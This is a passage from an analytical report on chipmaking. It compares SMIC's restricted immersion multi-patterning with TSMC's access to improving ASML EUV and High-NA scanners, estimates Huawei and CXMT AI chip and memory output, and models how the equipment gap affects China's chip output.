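3. An etcher removes the film from the tops of the ridges and the floor between them, but leaves it on the sides.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, so there are now twice as many lines as the scanner printed.
5. An etcher copies the pattern into the layer below.
6. The scanner prints one or more further patterns, which the fab uses to cut the lines wherever a wire should end.

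The ridges and the film set the distance between the lines, so an overlay error can't move one line closer to the next. Uneven film can still make the spacing irregular.

In quadruple patterning, the fab repeats the second to fifth steps, using the first set of walls as new ridges.

| Method | Finest pitch with a 38-nanometer scanner |
|---|---|
| Single exposure | 76 nm |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 38 nm |
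| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 19 nm |

SMIC's newest process, which it calls N+3, fits these limits closely. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor and measured its layers. The lowest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nanometers and appear to need quadruple patterning. The wires in the next two layers, with pitches of 38 and 40 nanometers, are just far enough apart for double patterning.

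This is why a 5-nanometer-class chip would be much harder to make. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometer chips if those two wiring layers shrank to about 35 nanometers. Both layers would then need quadruple patterning, which would raise costs and leave less room for error. Some Chinese fabs also have NXT:2000i and later scanners that they bought before the ban. The House Select Committee on the CCP says these scanners can make 5-nanometer chips, though probably at reduced yields.

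Quadruple patterning could in theory produce the 22-nanometer wire pitch planned for 2-nanometer chips, but the cost and the accuracy of the cuts become a problem well before the wires are that close together.

### One layer made two ways

Suppose a fab needs a layer of wires 16 nanometers wide, with 16-nanometer gaps between them. Assume one EUV exposure prints the wires and their ends together. With immersion, the fab uses quadruple patterning to make the lines and then cuts them. An immersion scanner can't print cuts very close together in one exposure, so assume the fab divides them among three exposures.

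| | One EUV exposure | Four immersion exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit the layer and any temporary layers | 1 step | 3 steps |
| Coat, expose, develop and measure | 4 | 16 |
| Etch and clean after each exposure | 2 | 8 |
| Coat ridges with film, etch it, remove ridges (twice) | 0 | 6 |
| Copy the patterns into lower layers | 0 | 4 |
| **Total steps** | **7** | **37** |
| **Scanner time per wafer** | **about 16 seconds** | **about 44 seconds** |

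The scanner times are based on 220 wafers an hour for EUV and 330 for immersion. At those speeds, a fab needs 2.7 immersion scanners to match one EUV scanner on this layer. The 30 extra steps also take up time on etchers, deposition machines and cleaners.

Overlay matters most for the cuts, because each has to sever one wire without touching its neighbors, which are 16 nanometers away. A cut 32 nanometers wide, centered on the wire, leaves 8 nanometers to spare on each side. An overlay error of 2.5 nanometers uses up almost a third of that margin, and variations in the cut's size use up more. If two exposures are each off by 2.5 nanometers in opposite directions, the distance between their cuts is off by 5 nanometers.

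Chipmakers don't publish their losses for individual steps, so the rates here are illustrative. If misalignment ruins 1% of the chips at each exposure and every step ruins another 0.1%, about 98% of the chips survive the EUV layer and 93% survive the immersion layer. After five such layers, about 92% survive with EUV and 68% with immersion. The immersion fab spends far more machine time on each wafer and gets about a quarter fewer working chips from it.

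### What SMIC makes, and how much

SMIC discloses little about its advanced processes, so the best evidence comes from taking its chips apart. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the N+3 process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and described the process as an evolution of SMIC's 7-nanometer technology. Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's 6-nanometer process, which uses some EUV. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin AI chips, has about 224 million.

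Despite its density, the Kirin 9030 performs only about as well as the processors in top Android phones from three years earlier. In integer calculations, Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's design rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields either. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calculates that if 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, the same density of defects would leave only about 12% of 800-square-millimeter chips working. The 70% is an assumption.

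Huawei's designs suggest yield is a problem. Its best AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimeters each. TSMC reportedly made many of those dies. The Ascend 950 of 2026, which relies much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the smaller dies would raise yield from about 18% to 35%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* noted that the first 2026 chip on Huawei's roadmap would be less powerful than the company's best existing chip.

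SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometers and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which it calls a conservative estimate. It expected Ascend chips to need at most 20,000.

Other designers want that capacity too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described limited capacity as a more immediate obstacle than chip design. Production may spread, however. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+3 and its predecessor to Hua Hong at the government's direction.

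*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity overall in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The "AI-related" chips behind that growth included power-management, controller and specialty memory chips, so revenue is weak evidence of how many AI processors SMIC makes.

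### Huawei's AI chips and CXMT's memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It breaks down its median estimate by where the chips' memory comes from.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese producer |
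| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

Memory, rather than SMIC's logic capacity, probably limits Huawei's Ascend output this year. About 140 Ascend 950 dies fit on a wafer. If 35% work, each wafer yields about 50 working dies, and the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would take roughly 3,600 wafers a month. Even at a 10% yield, they would take fewer than 13,000 a month, well below SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's capacity. The calculation leaves out packaging losses, and SMIC also makes phone chips and other customers' processors.

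Estimates of Huawei's past output vary widely. The House committee cited a US government assessment that Huawei would manufacture no more than 200,000 Ascend chips domestically in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for the year. Much of the difference may be because Epoch AI includes chips with dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

CXMT's ordinary DRAM is more advanced than its position in HBM might suggest. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some Kirin 9030 phones, with a density of about 0.3 gigabits per square millimeter, above the 0.20 limit in BIS's definition of an advanced chip. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that CXMT announced mass production of a newer DRAM generation in September 2026. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) still places CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory companies.

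HBM is harder to make because of the stacking. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will make 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for about 250,000 Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

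### Is China's output 1% to 2% of America's?

IAPS estimates that China will produce only 1% to 2% as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies do. The figure makes sense only as a measure of computing power, because Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be about a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

IAPS doesn't show how it reached the figure, but it closely matches an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another US think tank. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited that estimate as the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's figure is therefore 0.9% to 2.3% of the US figure.

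Other estimates are higher. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress itself estimated that the United States would produce 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026, which puts China at 2% to 5% of the US total. The range depends on the number format used to rate Nvidia's chips, which calculate faster with less precise numbers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) implied that Chinese fabs could produce the equivalent of somewhat more than 1 million Nvidia H200s. That would be about 5% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

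| Estimate for 2026 | Comparison | Chinese share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | China and US companies | 1–2% |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Feith | Huawei and the United States | 0.9–2.3% |
| Institute for Progress, December 2025 | China and the United States | 2–5% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei and Nvidia | Just under 4%, at most 6% |
| CNAS, set against Epoch AI's Nvidia figure | Chinese fabs' capacity and Nvidia | About 5% |

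Foreign parts explain much of the difference between the IAPS and Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's 4% includes every Ascend chip, even those with foreign memory. About 990,000 of the chips in its estimate probably have both logic and memory from Chinese fabs. Each has roughly half the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so together they equal about 500,000 H100s, or 2% of Nvidia's expected 23 million. Counting chips from Google, AMD and other American companies would lower that share.

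Counting other Chinese designers would raise the estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. IAPS's 1% to 2% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what China can make with its own fabs and memory, though possibly a little low. If chips that depend on foreign memory are included, 4% to 5% is more realistic for 2026.

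## How do equipment improvements reach TSMC?

TSMC can buy the best machines its suppliers sell, except for its fab in Nanjing, which depends on annual US approvals. It gets improvements by buying new models, upgrading the machines it already owns, working with suppliers' engineers inside its fabs, and helping develop equipment years before a process enters production. In return, it gives suppliers early orders, production data and requirements for the next model.

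### New EUV scanners

ASML's standard EUV scanners have become much faster and somewhat more accurate over three models. SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, lists the NXE:3600D at 160 wafers an hour, 18% more than the earlier NXE:3400C. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*, the next model, the NXE:3800E, started at more than 195, and ASML promised an upgrade to 220. ASML (2026) said in its first-quarter results that it had raised the rate again, to 230. A summary in MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives 260 for the successor, the NXE:3800F.

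| Scanner | Wafers an hour | Overlay between machines |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C | about 136 | 1.5 nm |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 1.1 nm |
| NXE:3800E at launch | 195 | below 1.1 nm |
| NXE:3800E after upgrade | 220 | 0.9 nm |
| NXE:3800E in 2026 | 230 | |
| NXE:3800F, specification | 260 | |
| Standard EUV in 2031, forecast | 330 | |

The rates of up to 220 wafers an hour assume a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimeter of resist. A model can also improve during its lifetime. ASML eventually got 185 wafers an hour from the NXE:3600D at the same dose.

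Some improvements begin in one type of scanner and move to another. High-NA optics slow a scanner down, so ASML built faster wafer stages to make up for it. Van Gerven reports that ASML then fitted these stages to the NXE:3800E, along with a more efficient light source. TSMC therefore benefited from High-NA development before it used a High-NA scanner in production. The NXE:3600D and ASML's newest DUV scanners also share an alignment system that uses 12 wavelengths of light.

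ASML doesn't always follow its own plans. An older roadmap reproduced by SemiWiki showed an NXE:4000F arriving around 2025 that would process more than 220 wafers an hour. ASML reached that speed by improving the NXE:3800E.

### The 1,000-watt light source

The higher speeds planned for the 2030s depend mainly on brighter light. The light source in ASML's first prototype EUV scanner, released in 2010, produced one watt, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Today's sources produce about 600 watts, and in February 2026 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source.

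A scanner needs such a powerful source because very little of the light reaches the wafer. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter, a 300-millimeter wafer receives about 21 joules. A scanner that finishes 230 wafers an hour spends less than 16 seconds on each, so the wafer receives about 1.4 watts on average, or 0.2% of the source's output. The mirrors absorb much of the rest.

Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on EUV light sources, told Reuters that the new source could sustain 1,000 watts under the conditions customers require. Evertiq (2026) reports that in the same interview, another ASML executive, Teun van Gogh, expected scanners to reach about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. ASML gave the date as 2031 when it published its first-quarter results. A rate of 330 wafers an hour would be 43% higher than today's 230.

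Light power would rise by 67%, from 600 to 1,000 watts, but speed would rise less because a scanner also spends time moving and aligning wafers. Faster stages could reduce that time. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, says ASML projects an eventual speed of 400 to 500 wafers an hour. The demonstration supports the plan for a brighter source, but the rest of the scanner has to work at the higher speed too, and ASML has years of work left before customers can use the new source.

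A fab can also use brighter light to give each wafer a larger dose without slowing down. EUV light arrives in relatively few photons, and their random distribution makes the edges of fine lines uneven. A larger dose reduces this unevenness, so TSMC could use part of the extra power to improve yield instead of speed.

### Upgrades to machines already in the fab

A new model helps only the fabs that can get one, and ASML planned to ship only about 65 standard EUV scanners to all its customers in 2026. Upgrades can improve many more machines at once, and ASML (2025) said it was upgrading some of the NXE:3800 scanners already at customers' fabs. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, later called upgrades the "easiest and fastest way" for customers to add capacity, according to ASML's transcript of an interview about its 2025 results.

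ASML reports sales of service and upgrades together, as "Installed Base Management."

| Quarter | Service and upgrades | Total sales | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | €2.1 billion | €7.7 billion | 27% |
| First quarter of 2026 | €2.5 billion | €8.8 billion | 28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | €2.8 billion | €9.3 billion | 30% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | €3.3 billion | €11.7 billion | 28% |

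The first two quarterly figures for 2026 come from ASML (2026) and the third from van der Ceelen (2026), in *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand*. The three total about €8.6 billion, more than the €8.2 billion ASML earned from this business in all of 2025. They include repairs and spare parts and cover every customer, so they don't show how much TSMC spent on upgrades.

Upgrades appear to explain much of the recent growth, and customers have good reason to buy them while new scanners are scarce. ASML's service and upgrade sales in the second quarter were €300 million higher than it had expected, because customers wanted more output from their machines (ASML, 2026). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said upgrades were again surprisingly strong in the third quarter, according to trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026).

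Some upgrades replace hardware, such as parts of the light source, while others change only the software. Dassen said that "a lot of the upgrade business is software led" and takes little machine time, according to the investment blog expansestocks (2026). Short downtime matters because fabs run around the clock, and every hour a scanner is idle delays wafers.

### What an upgrade adds to 100 scanners

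If a chipmaker upgraded 100 NXE:3800E scanners from their launch rate of 195 wafers an hour to 220, it would gain 2,500 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware and SemiWiki both give 220 as the rate after the throughput upgrade. To get the same increase without upgrading, the chipmaker would need about 13 more scanners running at the old rate, which is a fifth of the standard EUV scanners ASML planned to ship in 2026. If it later raised all 100 scanners to 230, the total gain would equal the output of about 18 scanners at the old rate.

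The 2,500 figure counts a wafer each time it is exposed. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the upgrade lets the fab finish at most 125 more wafers an hour.

Downtime reduces that gain. SemiWiki puts the availability of the NXE:3600D at about 93%. At that rate, the upgraded fleet would gain 2,325 exposures an hour instead of 2,500. The upgrade would still add as much capacity as about 13 new scanners, because new scanners would have downtime too.

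Installing the upgrade also takes time, and a scanner loses 4,680 exposures for each day it is idle. The upgrade then adds 600 exposures a day, so the chipmaker needs almost eight days to recover one day of lost production. If installation takes five days, the upgrade starts to increase total output after about 39 days of production.

Frequent upgrades could reduce a scanner's uptime enough to cancel out the gain in speed. In 2019, AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported that ASML's EUV scanners were running about 75% of the time on average, but about 85% for customers that accepted fewer updates. A scanner rated at 220 wafers an hour with 75% uptime averages 165, about the same as the 166 from one rated at 195 with 85% uptime. EUV scanners have since become more reliable, and software upgrades interrupt production less.

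The fab's other machines may limit the gain even more. If the coater/developer beside each scanner can process only 205 wafers an hour, the scanner gains 10 wafers an hour instead of 25, and upgrading the whole fleet adds about as much capacity as five more scanners. If etchers or deposition machines already limit the fab's output, faster scanners won't increase it.

### Engineers and machine data

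Suppliers keep engineers at or near large fabs to install machines, repair them and find out why one performs worse than another. A modern scanner constantly records data such as temperatures, light power and the position of its stages. If its overlay begins to drift, an engineer can compare its records with those of other scanners and with the fab's measurements of finished layers. The cause might be a worn part, a change in temperature or a wafer that an earlier machine bent.

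The fab can correct some of these errors without replacing anything. If measurements show that a pattern always lands slightly too far to the left, software can shift the next exposure to the right. It can also stretch or rotate the pattern to match a distorted wafer. When the machine's design causes the problem, the supplier can change the part or the software for other customers too.

A large fleet of scanners makes rare faults easier to find. Suppose a fault occurs about once every ten years on each scanner. A chipmaker with 100 scanners would see it about ten times a year, while one with five would see it about once every two years. The supplier's engineers would have far more cases to compare at the larger company.

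Better reliability can increase output as much as a new model can. A scanner that runs 93% of the time processes 24% more wafers than an equally fast one that runs 75% of the time. AnandTech's 2019 figure and SemiWiki's figure for the NXE:3600D may reflect different ways of measuring downtime, but ASML has clearly made its EUV scanners more reliable. SemiWiki puts their availability close to that of DUV scanners, which is about 95%.

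TSMC has to give its suppliers enough information to solve problems while protecting its manufacturing methods, because those suppliers usually work with Intel and Samsung too. A supplier's engineer may need to know how an etcher behaves on a particular layer, but not the full sequence of steps or the chip's yield.

### Machines for new transistors and backside power

TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which entered volume production in 2025, needed more than faster scanners because it is the company's first with gate-all-around transistors, which are built from stacked silicon sheets. TSMC's A16 process adds backside power, which moves the power wires to the back of the wafer. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors.

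Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron both sell machines for these changes.

| Task | Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Grow the stacked silicon and silicon-germanium layers | Epitaxy machines | |
| Remove the silicon-germanium between the sheets | Selective etchers | Selective etchers |
| Coat the sheets with insulator and metal | Deposition machines | Deposition machines |
| Prepare wafers for EUV printing | | Coater/developers |
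| Bond the wafer to a second one before work on its back | | Wafer bonders |
| Smooth the thinned back | Polishing machines | |
| Make the contacts and power wires on the back | Etching and deposition machines | Etching and deposition machines |

The table lists what the two companies sell, not which machines TSMC has chosen. TSMC rarely says whose machine it uses for a particular step, and other suppliers compete for most of this work.

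Better process tools often improve accuracy more than speed. Suppose the gap between two silicon sheets is 10 nanometers, and a deposition machine puts 2 nanometers of insulator on each side, leaving 6 nanometers for the metal gate. If the insulator is half a nanometer too thick on both sides, only 5 nanometers remain, a loss of 17%. If the thickness varies this way across a chip, its transistors could switch at different voltages. A machine that deposits a more even film could prevent this, even if it processes wafers no faster.

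Backside power creates a different problem, which is lining up the back of the wafer with the front. The fab first builds the transistors and the front wiring, then turns the wafer over and bonds it to a second wafer for support. It removes most of the original silicon, etches holes from the back to reach the transistors, and fills them with metal. Bonding and thinning can stretch the wafer slightly, so the holes may miss their targets even if the scanner is perfectly accurate. To keep the error small, the bonder, the polisher, the measuring machines and the scanner have to work together, which is hard to arrange if each supplier finishes its machine separately.

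### Developing equipment before production

Chipmakers and toolmakers therefore start working together long before a process is ready. On October 12, 2026, Applied Materials opened the EPIC Center, a research facility in Sunnyvale, California, where its engineers develop processes with engineers from chipmakers. Evertiq's *Applied Materials opens $5 billion EPIC Center in Silicon Valley* (2026) lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among the founding partners.

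Normally, materials research, machine development and trial production happen one after another, often at different sites. A promising metal might reach a chipmaker only after the toolmaker has built a machine to deposit it. If the metal then reacts badly with the next layer, the work may have to start again. At EPIC, the companies plan to do much of this in parallel, so a chipmaker can test the metal in its process while Applied is still designing the machine.

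Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said a breakthrough can take more than ten years to move from the laboratory to volume production (何, 2026, *應材斥資 50 億美元設矽谷研發中心 攜手台積電加速 AI 晶片創新*). Applied wants to cut that by at least 30%. A ten-year project begun when the center opened would then take seven years and reach production in about 2033. The center is too new to show whether this goal is realistic.

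At Applied's U.S. R&D center, TSMC plans to work on processes beyond 2 nanometers, lower-resistance wiring, and advanced packaging (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 美 반도체 R&D센터 공개…삼성·SK 참여*). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the center would give the company earlier access to new equipment. Intel and Samsung will have similar access, so the center doesn't give TSMC an obvious advantage over them. Dickerson said Applied would keep customers' teams apart and strictly limit access to their rooms and information.

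Applied Materials may invest up to $5 billion in its EPIC Center as the center grows, but it has not spent that much so far, according to *Applied Materials Opens EPIC Center, But $5bn Figure Is Fuzzy* (Holloway, 2026). Press reports often give the $5 billion as the center's cost. Applied plans to expand the center in stages as customers bring in projects.

The partners that 何 and 권 name include two Japanese equipment companies, Screen and Advantest, but not Tokyo Electron. Tokyo Electron still has to coordinate closely with ASML and TSMC, because its coater/developers must keep up with each faster EUV scanner and handle new resists.

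TSMC offers its suppliers three things that they can't easily get on their own:

- **Early orders.** TSMC's plans help a supplier decide what to develop and how much factory space to build.
- **Production data.** TSMC runs far more wafers through a machine than its supplier could afford to.
- **Requirements.** TSMC knows years ahead which materials and dimensions it is considering, and can tell a supplier that a new machine is too slow or too inaccurate before the design is final.

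A supplier can use much of what it learns at TSMC to improve machines for other customers. TSMC accepts this partly because it also benefits from what suppliers learn at Intel and Samsung, as it has with High-NA EUV.

### Why TSMC waited for High-NA EUV

ASML (2026) and TSMC announced on September 8 that TSMC plans to start using High-NA EUV in volume production in 2030. Intel already uses it for some layers of certain processors, and Samsung plans to use it for DRAM by 2028. Four customers were operating ten High-NA scanners in September, and ASML was shipping or installing three more (Huang, 2026, *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*).

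At TSMC's shareholder meeting in June, Wei denied rumors that the company wasn't investing in High-NA. He said it had already bought equipment for research, but it wasn't ready to use the technology for volume production (TechNews 科技新報, *台積電股東會》魏哲家：台積電已購入 High-NA EUV 進行研發，只是暫不投入量產*, 2026). Even so, *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) describes the 2030 commitment as a major shift, because TSMC had spent years playing down the technology's near-term value.

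Cost was an important reason TSMC waited to adopt High-NA EUV. A High-NA scanner costs about $400 million, and TSMC's engineers had other ways to keep improving their chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. High-NA prints finer features, but a fab gains little from this on layers that standard EUV can already print.

If a High-NA scanner costs twice as much as a standard one and works at the same speed, using it to replace one standard exposure doubles the scanner cost of that layer. Using it to replace two exposures keeps the scanner cost the same and lets the fab skip the etching and cleaning between them. This makes High-NA more attractive as more layers need multi-patterning. TSMC expects the number of layers that require High-NA to rise, mainly because AI chips will need more complex transistors.

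The size of TSMC's chips may be another reason. A standard EUV scanner can expose 26 by 33 millimeters at once, or 858 square millimeters, while a High-NA scanner can expose only half that, 429 square millimeters. A DRAM chip fits easily, but an 800-square-millimeter AI processor doesn't. Either the fab would have to expose the processor in two parts and join them precisely, which is called stitching, or the designer would have to split it into smaller chips. DRAM therefore gives Samsung an easier first use for High-NA than TSMC has, since TSMC makes many of the largest AI processors.

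ASML and TSMC want the industry to move from today's 6-by-6-inch reticles to 6-by-12-inch ones, which would let a High-NA scanner print the full area without stitching. They aim to have a pilot line for making the larger reticles by 2031 and to use them in chip production by 2033, so TSMC will have to begin with the smaller ones in 2030.

Intel adopted High-NA early to gain experience, installing the first commercial scanner in Oregon in 2024. By September 2026 it had processed more than one million wafers on High-NA machines, according to ASML (2026). That total includes tests and research as well as chips for sale. Intel says it can either stitch large chips together or design them to fit the smaller area.

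Intel started using High-NA EUV scanners before TSMC, but this hasn't yet let it make chips that TSMC couldn't make with standard EUV. Intel has approved both types of scanner for the same layers of its 18A process, and ASML reports that the yields match. The High-NA scanners give Intel more capacity and practical experience, but these layers don't need the finer resolution. Intel's production data help ASML improve the machines that TSMC will buy later.

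ASML (2026) says Samsung's plan would make it the first company to use High-NA for volume production of DRAM memory, and that finer printing should simplify the process. The announcement gives no date for using High-NA to make Samsung's logic chips.

While TSMC waits to adopt High-NA EUV, it will need more standard EUV scanners, and ASML reportedly plans to raise the price of those scanners. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* that the increases could cost TSMC billions of dollars. Higher prices would also reduce the savings from avoiding High-NA, especially on layers that need two exposures with a standard scanner.

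## Do the improvements widen the gap?

TSMC's machines keep getting better, and Chinese fabs can't buy the most important improvements. Whether TSMC is pulling further ahead depends on which of three gaps is measured:

- the gap in features, or how small and densely packed the transistors and wires are on chips in volume production
- the gap in output, or how many good advanced chips each side makes in a month
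- the gap in cost, or what each side pays for the same amount of computing

These gaps can move in different directions. A fab that gets better at making its existing chips narrows the output gap but not the feature gap. If it moves to finer features and its yield falls, the feature gap narrows while the other two may widen.

### How far SMIC is behind

| Date | TSMC | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 nanometers | |
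| 2020 | 6 and 5 nanometers | |
| 2022 | 3 nanometers | N+1, its first 7-nanometer-class process |
| 2023 | | N+2, also 7-nanometer class |
| Late 2025 | 2 nanometers (N2) | N+3, about as dense as TSMC's 6-nanometer process |
| 2028 | A14 (planned) | N+4 (possible), about as dense as TSMC's 5-nanometer process |

According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC made a 5-nanometer-class phone chip for Huawei in 2020. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* describes 2024 as the third year of 3-nanometer production, and N2 followed in the fourth quarter of 2025. C.C. Wei scheduled A14 for 2028 in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*. Ahmad and Wagner date the first reports of SMIC's N+1 chips to 2022, and heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* traces SMIC's N+2 to a 2023 Huawei phone chip.

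Measured in years, SMIC is falling further behind TSMC. It reached the 7-nanometer class about four years after TSMC, and the density of TSMC's 6-nanometer process about five years after. SMIC's N+4 process is only a projection by Ahmad and Wagner, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it for an AI chip in late 2028. SMIC would then reach the density of TSMC's 5-nanometer process eight years after TSMC did, or slightly sooner if a phone chip uses N+4 first.

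However, the ratio between the two companies' transistor densities is fairly stable. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's leading process has roughly twice as many transistors per square millimeter as SMIC's, and expects this to hold through 2030. Wei says TSMC's A14 will be close to 20% denser than its N2, and SMIC's N+4 would be about 20% denser than its N+3. SMIC's lag in years can still grow, because TSMC took some of its earlier steps very quickly. TSMC introduced its 6- and 5-nanometer processes in the same year, while SMIC may need three years to make the same increase in density.

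Density is a better measure here than the smallest feature on the chip. SMIC's tightest wires are closer together than those in Intel's Panther Lake processors. But SMIC's N+3 process is 38% less dense than the densest version of the Intel process used for Panther Lake, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

### Testing the argument

The argument that equipment improvements widen the gap assumes that frontier machines keep improving, that China can't buy the improvements, and that Chinese substitutes improve more slowly.

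There is good evidence that the machines keep improving. ASML's standard EUV scanners have sped up by almost 8% a year since 2019, and ASML's forecast for 2031 implies a similar pace. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer machines in Taiwan to make 3-nanometer chips and getting more wafers from its existing fabs.

But TSMC is expanding mainly by buying more machines, so its growth in output is weak evidence of how much each machine has improved. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on fabs and equipment in 2026, and is adding three 3-nanometer fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. A faster scanner can add output within weeks, but one that makes a new process possible may not affect the chips on sale for years. Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production.

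China can't buy the improvements to EUV and the best immersion scanners, but it can buy improvements to other tools. ASML's NXT:1980Di processed 275 wafers an hour when it came out in 2015. The current version, the 1980Fi, processes 330, and many Chinese fabs can buy it. Throughput rose 20% in about a decade, much more slowly than for EUV.

Chinese companies can also buy better packaging machines. Epoch AI finds that most machines used to bond chips or wafers together fall outside the export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonder, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

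IAPS says Chinese toolmakers have so far matched foreign ones only in simpler work such as packaging and testing chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, is more skeptical. The engineer concludes that "Time is Washington's friend," arguing that the chips China makes with its present scanners will become obsolete.

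However, a fab that lacks better machines can compensate in other ways besides buying new ones. It can improve its yield, run more of the machines it has, or put more silicon in each package. So even if all three premises are true, they show only that the gap in equipment grows, and the gap in chips may not grow with it.

### A model with made-up numbers

Suppose TSMC's output per machine rises 8% a year, while a restricted Chinese fab gets no new or upgraded machines. After five years, TSMC's output per machine has grown by a factor of 1.08^5, or about 1.47. If nothing else changes, the output gap is 47% wider.

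Suppose the Chinese fab raises its yield from 40% to 60% over the first two years, so it gets 1.5 times as many working chips from the same machines. Suppose also that TSMC's yield stays constant and its transistor density rises 6% a year, roughly the pace planned between N2 and A14, while the Chinese fab's density stays the same.

| Year | TSMC's output per machine | Chinese fab's yield | Chinese fab's output per machine | Output gap | Density gap |
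|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 60% | 1.50 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 60% | 1.50 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 1.59 | 60% | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 60% | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.79 |

Every number except the yields is relative to its starting level, so an output gap of 0.78 means TSMC's lead in working chips per machine has shrunk by 22%. That lead returns to almost its original size by year 5 and then keeps growing. The density gap grows throughout, so in year 5 TSMC's lead in working transistors per machine is 31% larger than at the start.

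The yields in this model are invented. The 8% annual growth is close to the rate at which EUV scanners have improved, but a whole fab improves more slowly if other machines limit its output. Still, the model shows why a few good years for a Chinese fab needn't mean that the controls have stopped working. Yield can't exceed 100%, and going from 60% to 100% would offset less than seven years of 8% growth.

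The Chinese fab could also match TSMC's productivity gains by adding 8% more machines each year. SemiAnalysis' forecast for SMIC's advanced capacity implies growth of about a third a year through 2027. The number of machines SMIC can buy therefore matters more for total output than whether TSMC's machines get 8% faster each year. But TSMC is adding machines too, so SMIC's expansion doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

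### What SMIC and Huawei can do without better scanners

SMIC has learned a lot about using the machines it has. From N+2 to N+3, it shrank the basic building blocks of its circuits enough to fit about 22% more in the same area without using EUV. Ahmad and Wagner also found that N+3 saves space by placing some electrical contacts directly above the transistors, which TSMC's 6-nanometer process doesn't do.

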